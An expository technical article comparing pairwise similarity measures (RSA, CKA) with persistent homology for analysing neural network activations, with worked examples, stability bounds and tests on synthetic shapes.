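# Higher-order structure in neural network representations: what topology and geometry add to pairwise similarity

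## Activations as points, and how similarity and holes are measured

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for a given input, such as an image or a sentence, is that layer's activation for the input. Researchers study activations to find out what information a network has extracted from its inputs and how it has arranged that information. Neuroscientists study brains in much the same way, using lists of responses from many neurons or recording sites.

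Most comparisons of activations measure how alike the network makes each pair of inputs, then summarise the results across all pairs. Topology, the study of the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending, describes a set of points by counting its separate pieces, the holes that the points run around and the cavities that they enclose. In the construction that this field mostly uses, a hole needs at least four points. Researchers use the term "higher-order structure" for structure like this, which belongs to three or more items jointly. Whether it adds anything about neural networks beyond what pairwise measures capture is an open question, and the answer depends on exactly what each method computes.

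### From a network to a table of distances

*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of comparison methods by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), represents a layer's activations on a fixed list of inputs as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. With $n$ inputs and $p$ neurons, each row is a point in $p$-dimensional space, so the layer gives a cloud of $n$ points. The next layer gives another cloud for the same inputs, usually in a space with a different number of dimensions.

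Researchers partly choose what counts as one point. A convolutional layer, the standard component of image networks, applies the same filters at every position of the image and outputs a three-dimensional block of numbers (channels by height by width). Most similarity measures flatten the whole block into one long vector per image. Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, kept only the position with the largest activation vector in each image, so a layer with $c$ channels gave one point with $c$ coordinates per image. They used ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and batches of 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The flattened and sampled point clouds come from the same layer but need not have the same shape, so a hole in one may be absent from the other.

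Given a cloud, one can measure the distance between every two points. The usual choice is the Euclidean distance,

$$d(x_i,x_j)=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{p}(x_{ik}-x_{jk})^2},$$

and the results fill a symmetric $n \times n$ table with zeros on its diagonal: the distance matrix, or representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) in neuroscience. It contains $n(n-1)/2$ distinct numbers, which for 1,000 inputs means 499,500. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, list two common alternatives: the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation of the two vectors, and the Mahalanobis distance, which is the Euclidean distance after a linear change of the space that evens out the measurement noise.

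The distance matrix "abstracts from the roles of individual neurons", as *Statistical inference on representational geometries* puts it, and this is the main reason for using it. A given neuron in one network has no natural counterpart in another network, let alone in a brain scan. But two distance matrices for the same inputs have the same size, and matching entries compare the same pair of inputs, whatever systems the matrices came from.

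### Cosine similarity, RSA and CKA

The simplest pairwise measure compares two activations within one representation. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x_i,x_j)=\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Lengthening or shortening either vector, or rotating the whole space, leaves it unchanged. Moving the origin does change it. Adding the same large vector to every activation shrinks all the angles between them towards zero, although no point has moved relative to any other.

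To compare two whole representations, one needs a second step. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes the distance matrices $D$ and $D'$ of the two representations, writes the entries above the diagonal of each as a list $v(D)$ and $v(D')$, and correlates the lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_S\big(v(D),\,v(D')\big).$$

Here $\rho_S$ is Spearman's correlation, which is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks. A high value means that pairs of inputs far apart in one representation are also far apart in the other. Nili and colleagues recommend ranks because a model may correctly predict which pairs are more dissimilar without predicting by how much, and because a brain scan may distort the distances nonlinearly. For models that predict many equal distances, they prefer Kendall's $\tau_A$, another rank correlation, because Spearman's tends to favour such simplified models over the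 true one.

With Euclidean distances, RSA stays the same under rotation, reflection, a shift of the whole cloud, uniform rescaling, and any distortion that preserves the order of the distances. The correlation distance doesn't depend on the length of each vector or on a constant added to all of a vector's coordinates, but a general rotation of the space can change it, because correlation subtracts each vector's average over neurons and a rotation can change that average.

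The third measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), replaces distances with inner products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activation matrices of two layers for the same inputs, and subtract from each column its mean. The linear version, which is the one in most common use, is

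$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula seems to compare neurons with neurons. An identity that Kornblith and colleagues use shows that it equally compares pairs of inputs:

$$\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2=\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)(y_i\cdot y_j).$$

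For each pair of inputs, CKA therefore multiplies the similarity in one representation by the similarity in the other. It then adds up the products and normalises the sum. The result lies between 0 and 1, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between two centred similarity matrices.

Linear CKA stays the same when the space is rotated, reflected, shifted or uniformly rescaled, but changes when the space is stretched along one axis, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. Earlier scores based on canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated linear combinations of neurons in two layers, stayed the same under any invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues proved that every score with this property fails for wide layers, because it gives the same value for all representations in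 which the activations of $n$ inputs span $n$ dimensions. They also argued that scale is informative, since networks trained from different random starting points develop similar directions of large variation.

Because linear CKA is sensitive to scale, it can miss structure in low-variance directions. When it is written in terms of principal components, its numerator weights each match between two components by the variance each explains. If a layer arranged its inputs in a ring within two low-variance directions while other directions varied much more, the ring would contribute almost nothing to the score. Switching to topology does not by itself solve this problem, because Euclidean distances also depend mainly on the high-variance directions.

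*System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that, under certain conditions, linear CKA is equivalent to RSA on a whitened distance matrix, which is corrected for the correlations among its entries. Both remain standard tools. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* counts CKA among the most widely used measures, and *MIPIC* (2026), a paper on training compact representations, still introduces it as a comparison of "pairwise similarity structure". Klabunde and colleagues cite work that favours a bias-corrected estimator of CKA, especially when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs.

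### Persistent homology, step by step

Persistent homology also begins with the distance matrix, but it builds a shape from the distances before it summarises anything. Choose a threshold $t$. Draw an edge between any two points that lie at most $t$ apart. Wherever three points all have edges to one another, fill in the triangle; wherever four do, fill in the solid tetrahedron; and continue in the same way for larger groups. The outcome is the Vietoris-Rips complex of the cloud $P$ at threshold $t$:

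$$\mathrm{VR}_t(P)=\{\sigma\subseteq P:\ \sigma\neq\emptyset,\ d(x,y)\le t\ \text{for all}\ x,y\in\sigma\}.$$

Each group $\sigma$ is a simplex: a point, an edge, a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional counterpart.

Homology then describes holes using linear algebra. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) uses coefficients 0 and 1 by default, with the rule $1+1=0$. A sum of edges is then a set of edges, because an edge that occurs twice cancels out. The boundary of an edge is its two endpoints, and the boundary of a triangle is its three edges. A cycle is a set of edges whose boundary is zero, which means that each point touches an even number of them, as on a closed path. A cycle that is the boundary of a patch of filled triangles surrounds no hole. The first homology group, $H_1$, consists of the cycles,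 with these boundaries treated as zero.

The same recipe works in every dimension $k$. If $Z_k$ is the space of cycles and $B_k$ the space of boundaries, then

$$H_k=Z_k/B_k,\qquad \beta_k=\dim Z_k-\dim B_k.$$

$\beta_k$ is the $k$-th Betti number. $\beta_0$ counts connected clusters, $\beta_1$ counts loops, and $\beta_2$ counts voids, the hollow spaces inside closed surfaces.

Four inputs whose activations sit at the corners of a unit square illustrate these ideas. Their six pairwise distances take only two values, 1 for the four sides and $\sqrt2\approx1.414$ for the two diagonals, so the complex changes only at those two thresholds.

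| Threshold | What the complex contains | $\beta_0$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0\le t<1$ | four separate points | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| $1\le t<1.414$ | four points and the four sides | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $t\ge1.414$ | all six edges, four triangles, one solid tetrahedron | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At $t=1$ all four sides enter the complex. Three of them join the four points into one cluster through three merges, and the fourth closes the loop. At $t\approx1.414$ the diagonals enter, so there are six edges on four points and $6-4+1=3$ independent cycles. The boundaries of the four triangles that enter at the same time span all three cycles, so $\beta_1=3-3=0$ and the loop is gone. The triangles form a closed shell, which would count as a void if the solid tetrahedron did not also enter at this moment. A flat square can produce a tetrahedron because the complex depends only on which points lie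 within $t$ of one another.

A barcode records this history as intervals. In $H_0$, the square has four bars that begin at 0; three end at 1 and the last never ends. In $H_1$, it has a single bar, from 1 to 1.414. A persistence diagram shows that bar as the point $(1, 1.414)$. The method covers every threshold, so it doesn't require picking the right one in advance, which nobody knows how to do for real activations.

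*Topological Persistence and Simplification* (Edelsbrunner, Letscher and Zomorodian, 2002) proposed classing a topological change as feature or noise by how long it lasts as the complex grows, which is the length of its bar. The square's bar is short because four points are a poor sample of a ring. Twelve points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 give a longer bar. Their loop appears at about 0.52, the distance between neighbours, and triangles fill it at about 1.73. Scattered points also form loops by chance, mostly brief ones, so an analyst who reports a loop in a layer needs some estimate of how long a bar chance alone would produce.

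An analyst hopes to use the long bars to recover the Betti numbers of the shape the points come from. In the order $(\beta_0,\beta_1,\beta_2)$, a disc has $(1,0,0)$, meaning one piece and no holes, and a circle has $(1,1,0)$. A torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, has $(1,2,1)$. One of its two loops runs the long way round the ring and the other runs round the tube. Neither can shrink to a point without leaving the surface. The void is the inside of the tube. Different shapes can have the same Betti numbers. A disc, a straight line and a single point all have $(1,0,0)$, so a layer that spreads its inputs along a line has the same Betti numbers as one that spreads them over a disc.

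Computation also limits the analysis. A set of 1,000 points has 499,500 possible edges, about 166 million possible triangles and about 41 billion possible tetrahedra, and finding voids requires the tetrahedra. Ballester and colleagues mention that, in practice, analysts may cap the dimension of the simplices.

### Where the methods came from

Persistent homology comes from computational topology. By 1990, Patrizio Frosini and collaborators had developed an equivalent of its $H_0$ part to analyze shapes. Vanessa Robins developed the general idea in 1999 while studying spaces known only through samples. Edelsbrunner and colleagues, working independently around 2000, introduced a fast algorithm.

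RSA came from neuroscience. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) used distance matrices to test computational models against brain recordings without having to match model units to recording channels. Machine learning researchers adopted the approach about a decade later. Kornblith and colleagues name RSA as an inspiration and took the CKA formula from earlier work on kernel methods. Statisticians had known the linear version since 1976 as the RV coefficient. Topologists also began studying neural networks, and by 2023 Ballester and colleagues found more topological studies of activations and internal representations than of any other aspect of these networks.

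### What a score can leave out

The two traditions measure different things, and the unit square gives a small example of how they differ. In this example, a hypothetical network places four inputs at the corners of the square, and we compare it with four other networks that arrange the same inputs differently. We calculate the values from the formulas above, using Euclidean distances for RSA.

| Second arrangement | RSA with the square | Linear CKA with the square | Loop in the barcode |
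|---|---|---|---|
| The square, rotated and doubled in size | 1 | 1 | from 2 to 2.83 |
| A rectangle with sides 2 and 1 | 0.87 | 0.86 | from 2 to 2.24 |
| The square, with two neighbouring inputs exchanged | −0.50 | 0.50 | from 1 to 1.41 |
| A rhombus made of two equilateral triangles of side 1 | 0.63 | 0.89 | none |

Swapping two inputs sharply lowers both pairwise scores but does not change the barcode, because a barcode does not record which input each point represents. Two networks could both arrange the days of the week in a ring, one in calendar order and the other at random, and have identical barcodes. The pairwise scores retain information about which point is which day, and that information matters to anyone studying meaning.

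The rhombus shows the opposite failure. Its short diagonal is as long as its sides, so the triangles fill in as soon as the edges appear, and no loop ever forms. Yet by linear CKA the rhombus is closer to the square than the rectangle is, even though the rectangle has a loop. This happens because CKA sums contributions from all pairs, while the distances between particular pairs determine when a loop appears and disappears. RSA gives the opposite ranking, but its exact value means little with only six distances. It jumps to 0.98 if the short diagonal is very slightly longer than the sides and drops to 0 if it is very slightly shorter.

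So a pairwise score can fail to track a hole. This follows from arithmetic, but it is little evidence about trained networks, whose point clouds have thousands of points in hundreds of dimensions and a shape nobody chose beforehand. The useful question is whether a trained network's representation can have structure among three or more inputs that a pairwise score does not show, and whether that structure is common or important enough to justify the extra methods.

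The literature often conflates three claims: that the activations contain a loop, that RSA or CKA fails to detect it, and that the network uses it. A long bar in a barcode is evidence for the first but doesn't establish the other two. Showing the second requires computing RSA or CKA on the same activations and finding that the scores don't reflect the loop. As for the third, the activations may form a ring only because the data do, as with photographs of one object from every side, and later layers may not use it. To show that they do, an experimenter has to alter the ring and check whether the network's output changes.

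## What a matrix of pairwise distances already determines

Persistent homology and RSA start from the same table of pairwise distances, so part of the question of what topology adds is mathematical and can be settled without training a network. That part concerns how much information about a point cloud's shape the table contains, and how much of it remains when RSA or CKA reduces the table to one number.

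### From distances back to points

Suppose someone discards the activations of a layer and keeps only the Euclidean distances $d_{ij}$ between them. Place input 1 at the origin. The length of every other vector is then its distance from input 1, and expanding the squared distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ gives

$$x_i\cdot x_j=\tfrac12\big(d_{1i}^2+d_{1j}^2-d_{ij}^2\big).$$

Three distances give each inner product, and an eigendecomposition of the table of inner products gives coordinates for the points. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues, 2015) describes this procedure, which statisticians call classical multidimensional scaling. The rebuilt cloud differs from the original only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. The paper applies the procedure to train times between five Swiss cities and, after rotating and scaling the output, gets a fairly good map.

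For example, suppose the corners of a unit square are numbered 1 to 4 in order, with corner 1 as the origin. Corner 1 is at distances 1, $\sqrt2$ and 1 from corners 2, 3 and 4. Corners 2 and 4 therefore have length 1 and inner product $\tfrac12(1+1-2)=0$, so they are perpendicular. Corner 3 has length $\sqrt2$ and inner product $\tfrac12(1+2-1)=1$ with each of them, so it is their sum. This recovers the square, but not its original orientation.

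Putting input 1 at the origin is an arbitrary choice. Putting the average of the cloud there instead gives the centred table of inner products that linear CKA compares:

$$K=-\tfrac12\,J D^{(2)} J,\qquad J=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}.$$

Here $D^{(2)}$ holds the squared distances, and multiplying by $J$ on both sides subtracts the row and column averages. The formula rests on results by Schoenberg and by Young and Householder from the 1930s. *Universal optimality of the double-centred matrix under unitarily invariant norms* (de las Heras Santos, Falcó and Muñoz Almaraz, 2026) restates the classical theorem that a distance matrix comes from points in Euclidean space exactly when $K$ has no negative eigenvalues, and that the rank of $K$ is the smallest number of dimensions that can hold the points. Linear CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances therefore work from equivalent tables, and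 either table fully determines the shape of the cloud.

A matrix built from a dissimilarity other than Euclidean distance may describe a different cloud. Correlation distance, for example, is half the squared Euclidean distance between two activations after each has had its own mean subtracted and been scaled to length 1. A matrix of correlation distances therefore determines the shape of this standardised cloud but not that of the original. If a layer's activations formed a loop partly because their lengths varied, standardising them could destroy the loop before any topological analysis.

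### A barcode needs nothing but the matrix

Building a Vietoris-Rips complex requires only pairwise distances. Ballester and colleagues define the construction for any symmetric dissimilarity in which no point is farther from itself than from another point, so it doesn't require coordinates. They also note that each end of each finite bar equals the dissimilarity of some pair of points. In the unit square, these pairs are a side and a diagonal. In a cloud of a thousand activations, some pair of inputs also determines each end.

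The connection to the distance matrix is even simpler for clusters. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIPS*, a study of how language models represent ambiguous and contradictory questions, that the finite $H_0$ bars end at the lengths of the links in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. A standard graph algorithm can compute these lengths from the matrix without any topological methods. Finding loops takes more of the matrix, since the tree's link lengths don't reveal them.

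Persistent homology adds no data to the distance matrix, so two point clouds with equal matrices have equal barcodes in every dimension. A barcode and a pairwise similarity score both summarize the same matrix, but the barcode can still be useful because it can retain structure that the score averages away.

### What a perfect score guarantees

Linear CKA, the cosine of the angle between two centred tables $K$ and $K'$, equals 1 exactly when one table is a positive multiple of the other, which *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes as both lying on the same ray. If $K'=cK$, then

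$$d_{ij}'^{\,2}=K'_{ii}+K'_{jj}-2K'_{ij}=c\,d_{ij}^2,$$

so every distance in the second cloud is $\sqrt c$ times the matching distance in the first. Each group of points enters the second complex at $\sqrt c$ times its old threshold, and the second barcode is the first one stretched by that factor. A CKA of exactly 1 therefore rules out any topological difference except scale.

RSA usually uses Spearman's correlation, and a correlation of 1 guarantees only that the pairs of inputs, ranked by distance, have the same order in both matrices, provided no two distances in a matrix are equal. As the threshold rises, edges therefore enter both complexes in the same order. Since the edges determine which triangles and larger groups are present, both clouds pass through the same sequence of complexes. In *Clique topology of real symmetric matrices*, Curto, Giusti and Itskov (2015) prove that the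 off-diagonal entries of two symmetric matrices have the same order if and only if an increasing function turns the entries of one into those of the other. They build their topological measures from that order alone.

Two representations can produce the same sequence of complexes but bars of different lengths, because ranks ignore how far apart two thresholds are. Suppose one rectangle has sides 1 and 1.01 and another has sides 1 and 10. In both, the short sides come first, then the long sides, then the diagonals, and ties fall on the same pairs, so RSA between the rectangles is exactly 1. Yet the loop lasts from 1.01 to 1.42 in the near-square and only from 10 to 10.05 in the long rectangle, where most analysts would dismiss it as noise. Linear CKA, which is sensitive to such stretching, gives 0.72.

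So if two representations differ topologically, their CKA is below 1. Their RSA score is also below 1 if they differ in which holes form or in what order, but it may still be 1 if they differ only in how long the holes last. Real comparisons rarely reach 1, so the practical question is how much the topology can differ when the score is slightly lower.

### How much can change below a perfect score

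A theorem limits how far a barcode can move when the distances do. It uses the bottleneck distance between two barcodes. Pair each bar in one barcode with a bar in the other, or with a bar of length zero, and note the largest shift in any endpoint; the bottleneck distance is the smallest value that this largest shift can take over all pairings. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, prove that this distance is at most twice the Gromov-Hausdorff distance between the clouds. When both clouds represent the same list of inputs, the theorem implies

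$$d_b\le 2\,d_{GH}\le \max_{i,j}\,\lvert d_{ij}-d'_{ij}\rvert .$$

Suppose no distance changes by more than $\varepsilon$. If the members of a group lie within $t$ of one another in the first cloud, they lie within $t+\varepsilon$ of one another in the second, and vice versa. Each cloud's complex at scale $t$ is therefore contained in the other's at scale $t+\varepsilon$, so no bar can shift by more than $\varepsilon$.

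A loop whose bar has length $L$ can't vanish unless some pairwise distance changes by at least $L/2$. In the unit square the bar has length 0.414, so removing it requires a change of at least 0.207. A change of that size is enough. If the four sides lengthen to 1.207 and the two diagonals shorten to 1.207, the corners form a regular tetrahedron, so all six edges enter together and no loop forms.

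The bound depends on the largest change in any one distance, whereas RSA and CKA pool the changes over all pairs. For example, if the activations for 1,000 inputs lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, their loop forms at a threshold near 0 and lasts until about 1.73. Moving a single activation to the centre changes 999 of the 499,500 distances, or 0.2 per cent. At threshold 1, the central point now joins every other point, and the triangles between it and the ring fill the hole. The loop therefore ends at 1, which shortens its bar by about two fifths. The formulas for RSA and linear CKA both give a similarity of 0.999 between the two clouds.

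A CKA score also limits how much any individual distance can differ between two clouds. When each centred table is divided by its Frobenius norm, the squared norm of the difference between the two tables is $2(1-\mathrm{CKA})$, so no squared distance, in these normalised units, can differ by more than $2\sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{CKA})}$. For the ring of 1,000 points, this worst case falls below the average squared distance only when CKA exceeds 0.999999. At any lower value, the score alone doesn't rule out a change in some distance as large as a typical distance. For most pairs of clouds, the distances will differ by much less than the worst case, but the score alone isn't enough to identify those pairs.

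A ring with one point in its centre is still a ring with one odd input, and many researchers would prefer a measure that barely reacts to that input. Sensitivity to a few distances lets persistent homology detect structure that pooling hides, but it also lets one corrupted activation shorten a long bar, so the barcode isn't simply the better measure. The stability theorem doesn't rule out such errors, because it guarantees a small change in the barcode only if every distance changes little. Jiang and colleagues need the same assumption for their theorem, which shows that features of the barcode can separate well-posed questions from certain ill-posed ones. They require every measured distance to be within a fixed error of its reference value, so a small average error isn't enough.

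A high pairwise score, such as a CKA of 0.99, can therefore occur when every distance has changed only slightly or when a few have changed a lot. In the first case, any loop present in only one cloud must have a short bar, while in the second the bar may be long. A researcher can tell which case applies from the largest changes in the matrix, without computing any homology.

### One barcode, many clouds

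The distance matrix determines the barcode, but the matrix can't be recovered from the barcode. Barcodes discard the identity of the inputs, and even clouds that no relabelling could match can share a barcode. For example, one cloud might have four points on a straight line, each at distance 1 from the next, while another has a central point and three others evenly spaced around it in a plane, each at distance 1 from the centre. In both clouds, three $H_0$ bars end at 1, the fourth never ends, and no loop or void appears at any threshold, so the barcodes are identical.

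Pairwise scores do distinguish them. If the second point on the line is matched to the centre of the star, RSA between the two is 0.42 and linear CKA is 0.66. In a layer where three categories branch from a common root, the difference between a path and a star could be the main finding, and a barcode would miss it.

A barcode discards more of the distance information as the number of points grows. A set of 1,000 distinct points has 499,500 pairwise distances but only 999 finite $H_0$ bars, plus any bars for loops and voids. Equal barcodes are therefore weak evidence that two networks represent their inputs alike. A clear difference between barcodes is stronger evidence that the representations differ, because some distances must have changed.

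### Testing three points at once

One objection is that the Vietoris-Rips complex is a shortcut, because it fills in a triangle whenever the three edges are present, without checking the three points together. The Čech complex checks each group directly and includes it when the balls of radius $r$ around its points all share at least one location in the surrounding space.

An equilateral triangle of side 1 shows the difference. The balls around its corners meet in pairs at radius 0.5, so all three edges are present, but the centre of the triangle stays uncovered until the radius reaches $1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$. Between these two radii, the Čech complex has a loop made of three points. The Vietoris-Rips complex fills the triangle as soon as its three edges appear, so its loops need at least four points.

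The values at which the loop appears and disappears depend on how the Čech complex is defined. Ballester and colleagues use balls of radius $t/2$, so that edges enter both complexes at the same $t$, and the loop in the triangle then lasts from 1 to about 1.155. Chazal and colleagues call this version the ambient Čech complex and distinguish it from an intrinsic one, in which the balls must share a point of the cloud. There, the edges and the triangle all enter at radius 1, so there is again no loop.

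The Čech complex tests triples of points, but the pairwise distances still determine the results. Three side lengths fix a Euclidean triangle, and the triangle fixes the radius of the smallest ball that encloses it, which is the radius at which the three balls first meet. The same holds for larger groups, because the matrix determines the shape of the whole point cloud. The choice of complex also has a limited effect. By Jung's theorem, any group of points no more than $t$ apart fits in a ball of radius $t/\sqrt2$, so the Čech complex includes each group at no more than about 1.41 times the radius at which its last edge enters. Researchers mostly use the Vietoris-Rips complex because it is easier to compute. This changes which loops are visible, but both complexes are built from the same distances.

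### Three meanings of "beyond pairwise"

Papers on topology and neural networks often claim to go beyond pairwise analysis. This claim can mean at least three things, and the mathematics above applies differently to each.

"Higher-order" can mean using information about the activations that the distance matrix lacks. Neither complex does this when it is built from Euclidean distances. A method that did would have to use either properties that change when the cloud is rotated or shifted, such as which neuron carries which signal, or information from outside the cloud, such as labels or the network's output.

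In a more modest sense, a method goes beyond a pairwise score if it detects a difference that RSA or CKA misses. Persistent homology can do this, as the ring example shows, but whether it does so for a given pair of trained networks has to be tested. A fair comparison would also include simple statistics of the distance matrix, such as the largest change in any distance or the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, since these can also detect differences that RSA and CKA miss.

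"Pairwise similarity" can also refer to correlations between pairs of units (neurons in a network or a brain) rather than distances between pairs of inputs. Three units can be jointly dependent even if every pair is uncorrelated. A table of correlations between units misses this dependence, but the distance matrix of the inputs preserves it because it determines the entire point cloud up to rotation, reflection and shift.

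Topological methods can also rely entirely on correlations between pairs of units. Giusti, Pastalkova and colleagues (2015), in *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations*, recorded 88 place cells, neurons in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Using only the correlation between each pair of cells, they added edges from the strongest correlation to the weakest and counted the holes at each step. The counts were about a tenth of those from shuffled versions of the correlation matrix and matched those from distances between random points in space. Unlike eigenvalues, the usual summary of such a matrix, these counts don't change when a measuring instrument distorts the correlations nonlinearly but preserves their order.

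Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, use persistent homology to compare language models' activations on normal and adversarial inputs. They write that persistent homology "captures higher-order relational information" and that the Vietoris-Rips complex "goes beyond the pairwise interactions" in the graph of nearby points. By their definition, however, a group of points enters the complex whenever every pair in it is connected, so the graph determines the complex. Their claim is false if it is about the data the method uses, but it may be true if it is about summaries, because a count of loops expresses a relation among many points that no single distance expresses. Their most prominent statistic gives this second reading little support, because it is the average threshold at which $H_0$ bars end, which equals the average link length in the minimum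 spanning tree.

*The topology of representational geometry* (2025), which proposes comparing brain representations by their barcodes, makes the stronger claim that distance matrices "do not encode the topology of data space". But it also explains that persistent homology, which produces the barcodes, takes a distance matrix as input, and the two statements can't both be true. In its motivating example, a torus is flattened into a ring-shaped band. The distance matrices of the two shapes have a Spearman correlation of 0.986, even though the shapes have different numbers of loops. The paper raises the question of whether the matrices or the correlation is at fault. The correlation is, because the barcodes that distinguish the shapes are computed from those same matrices.

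The paper adds that a round cluster of points and the same cluster with a small hole in its middle have similar covariance matrices. This is true, and the covariances can even match exactly, as they do for a circle of radius 1 and a Gaussian cloud with variance one half in each direction. But covariance describes pairs of coordinates, which here are units. The example shows that correlations between units can fail to reveal a hole. It doesn't show this for distances between inputs, which clearly differ between a circle and a filled cloud.

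Jiang and colleagues are more accurate when they write that their clusters and loops are both "determined by the pairwise geometry of the token cloud" and summarise different aspects of it. On this view, any advantage of topology must come from how it summarises the distances, and showing that advantage requires comparing topology with other summaries of the same distances.

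## Tests on data whose shape is known

With synthetic data, an experimenter chooses the shape and can then check whether a method finds it. These tests show when a barcode is trustworthy and which checks a claimed loop should pass, but not which shapes trained networks form.

### A torus and its flattened copy

*The topology of representational geometry* compares 1,000 points on a torus with their projection onto an annulus (a flat ring). The projection presses the top of the tube onto the bottom, which removes the loop around the tube, but the Spearman correlation between the two distance matrices is still 0.986.

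The paper doesn't state how thick the tube is, although thickness affects both the correlation and the lost loop. Let $R$ be the radius of the circle at the centre of the tube and $r$ the radius of the tube itself. For a dense, even sample, linear CKA between the torus and the annulus is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\Big(1+\frac{b^2}{2a^2}\Big)^{-1/2},\qquad a=\tfrac12R^2+\tfrac34r^2,\qquad b=\tfrac12r^2,$$

where $a$ is the variance in each horizontal direction and $b$ the variance in height, which the projection deletes. In the torus's barcode, the loop round the tube ends at $\sqrt3\,r$. The loop round the ring ends at $\sqrt3\,(R-r)$, because the shortest way round runs along the inner edge. With $R=1$, the formulas give these values:

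| Tube radius | Linear CKA, torus and annulus | Tube loop ends at | Ring loop ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99998 | 0.17 | 1.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.43 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.75 | 0.978 | 1.30 | 0.43 |

A thinner tube brings the CKA score closer to 1 but also shortens the second loop's bar. At a tube radius of 0.1, neighbouring points in a sample of 1,000 lie roughly 0.06 apart, so the bar is short and an analyst could easily mistake the loop for noise. At a radius of 0.5, the two loops' bars are equally long, yet CKA and the Pearson correlation between the squared distances are both still 0.992. The example therefore doesn't depend on the second loop being small enough to dismiss as noise.

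The distance matrices differ substantially for some pairs of points, even though their correlation is high. Two points at the top and bottom of the tube, at the same place on the ring, are $2r$ apart on the torus and coincide on the annulus. With a tube radius of 0.5, that distance falls from 1 to 0, while the largest distance on the torus is 3. Few pairs change this much, so the correlation barely drops. A list of the largest changes would expose the difference, and the barcode would also show that a loop had disappeared. Small random shifts of the points could also lower the correlation to 0.986 while leaving both loops intact, so the correlation alone is little evidence of whether the topology changed.

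### What barcodes recover in two and three dimensions

Turkeš, Montúfar and Otter (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Persistent Homology*, tested the method on a larger collection of 20 shapes in two and three dimensions, four each with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9 holes. They drew 50 clouds of 1,000 points from each shape. A classifier given only the lengths of the ten longest $H_1$ bars counted the holes well. Their full topological method outperformed classifiers trained on the distance matrices, as well as PointNet, a neural network designed for point clouds. It remained accurate when they added noise or outliers to the test clouds.

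Mathematically, the relevant comparison is between a barcode and other uses of the same distances, and this test comes close to it. It suggests that the number of holes is much easier to read from a barcode than from the raw distance matrix. But some of that advantage may arise because the matrix depends on the arbitrary order of the points and the barcode doesn't. A histogram of the distances would be a fairer comparison, because it also ignores that order.

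Turkeš and colleagues also predicted curvature from clouds of 500 points on discs cut from flat, spherical and saddle-shaped surfaces. None of the discs has a hole, and all have the same Betti numbers, $(1,0,0)$, so the information about curvature must come from the lengths of short bars that most analysts would discard as noise. *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings* (2026) likewise warns that length alone doesn't determine whether a feature is noise or scientifically meaningful.

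### Noise in many dimensions

A network layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and there the method is much less reliable. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, placed 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1 in a space of $d$ dimensions and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate. If two points lie $\delta$ apart on the clean circle, their expected squared distance afterwards is

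$$\delta^2+2\sigma^2d.$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $d=50$, the noise adds 6.25 on average to each squared distance, while no squared distance on the clean circle exceeds 4. Neighbours are then about 2.5 apart and opposite points about 3.2 apart. A loop that lasted from nearly 0 to 1.73 now lasts from roughly 2.5 to 3.04. Individual distances also vary by about 0.25 around their expected values, which is enough to produce chance loops in the same range and hide the true one.

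Damrich and colleagues scored barcodes in which they expected one loop by taking the difference in length between the longest and second-longest $H_1$ bars and dividing it by the length of the longest. They set the score to zero if every bar ended before 1.25 times its starting threshold. With Euclidean distances in 50 dimensions, the score fell to zero at a noise level of about 0.2. At a noise level of 0.25, the loop was undetectable beyond about 30 dimensions. Noise shortens the bar for a different reason in two dimensions, where it moves points into the middle of the circle and the hole fills at a smaller threshold.

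Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*, prove a general version of this result. As the number of noisy dimensions grows and the number of points stays fixed, the bars for loops and voids in the Vietoris-Rips complex start and end at ever higher thresholds, but their lengths stay bounded. The theorem concerns point clouds with more dimensions than points, which are common when someone runs a few hundred prompts through a large language model.

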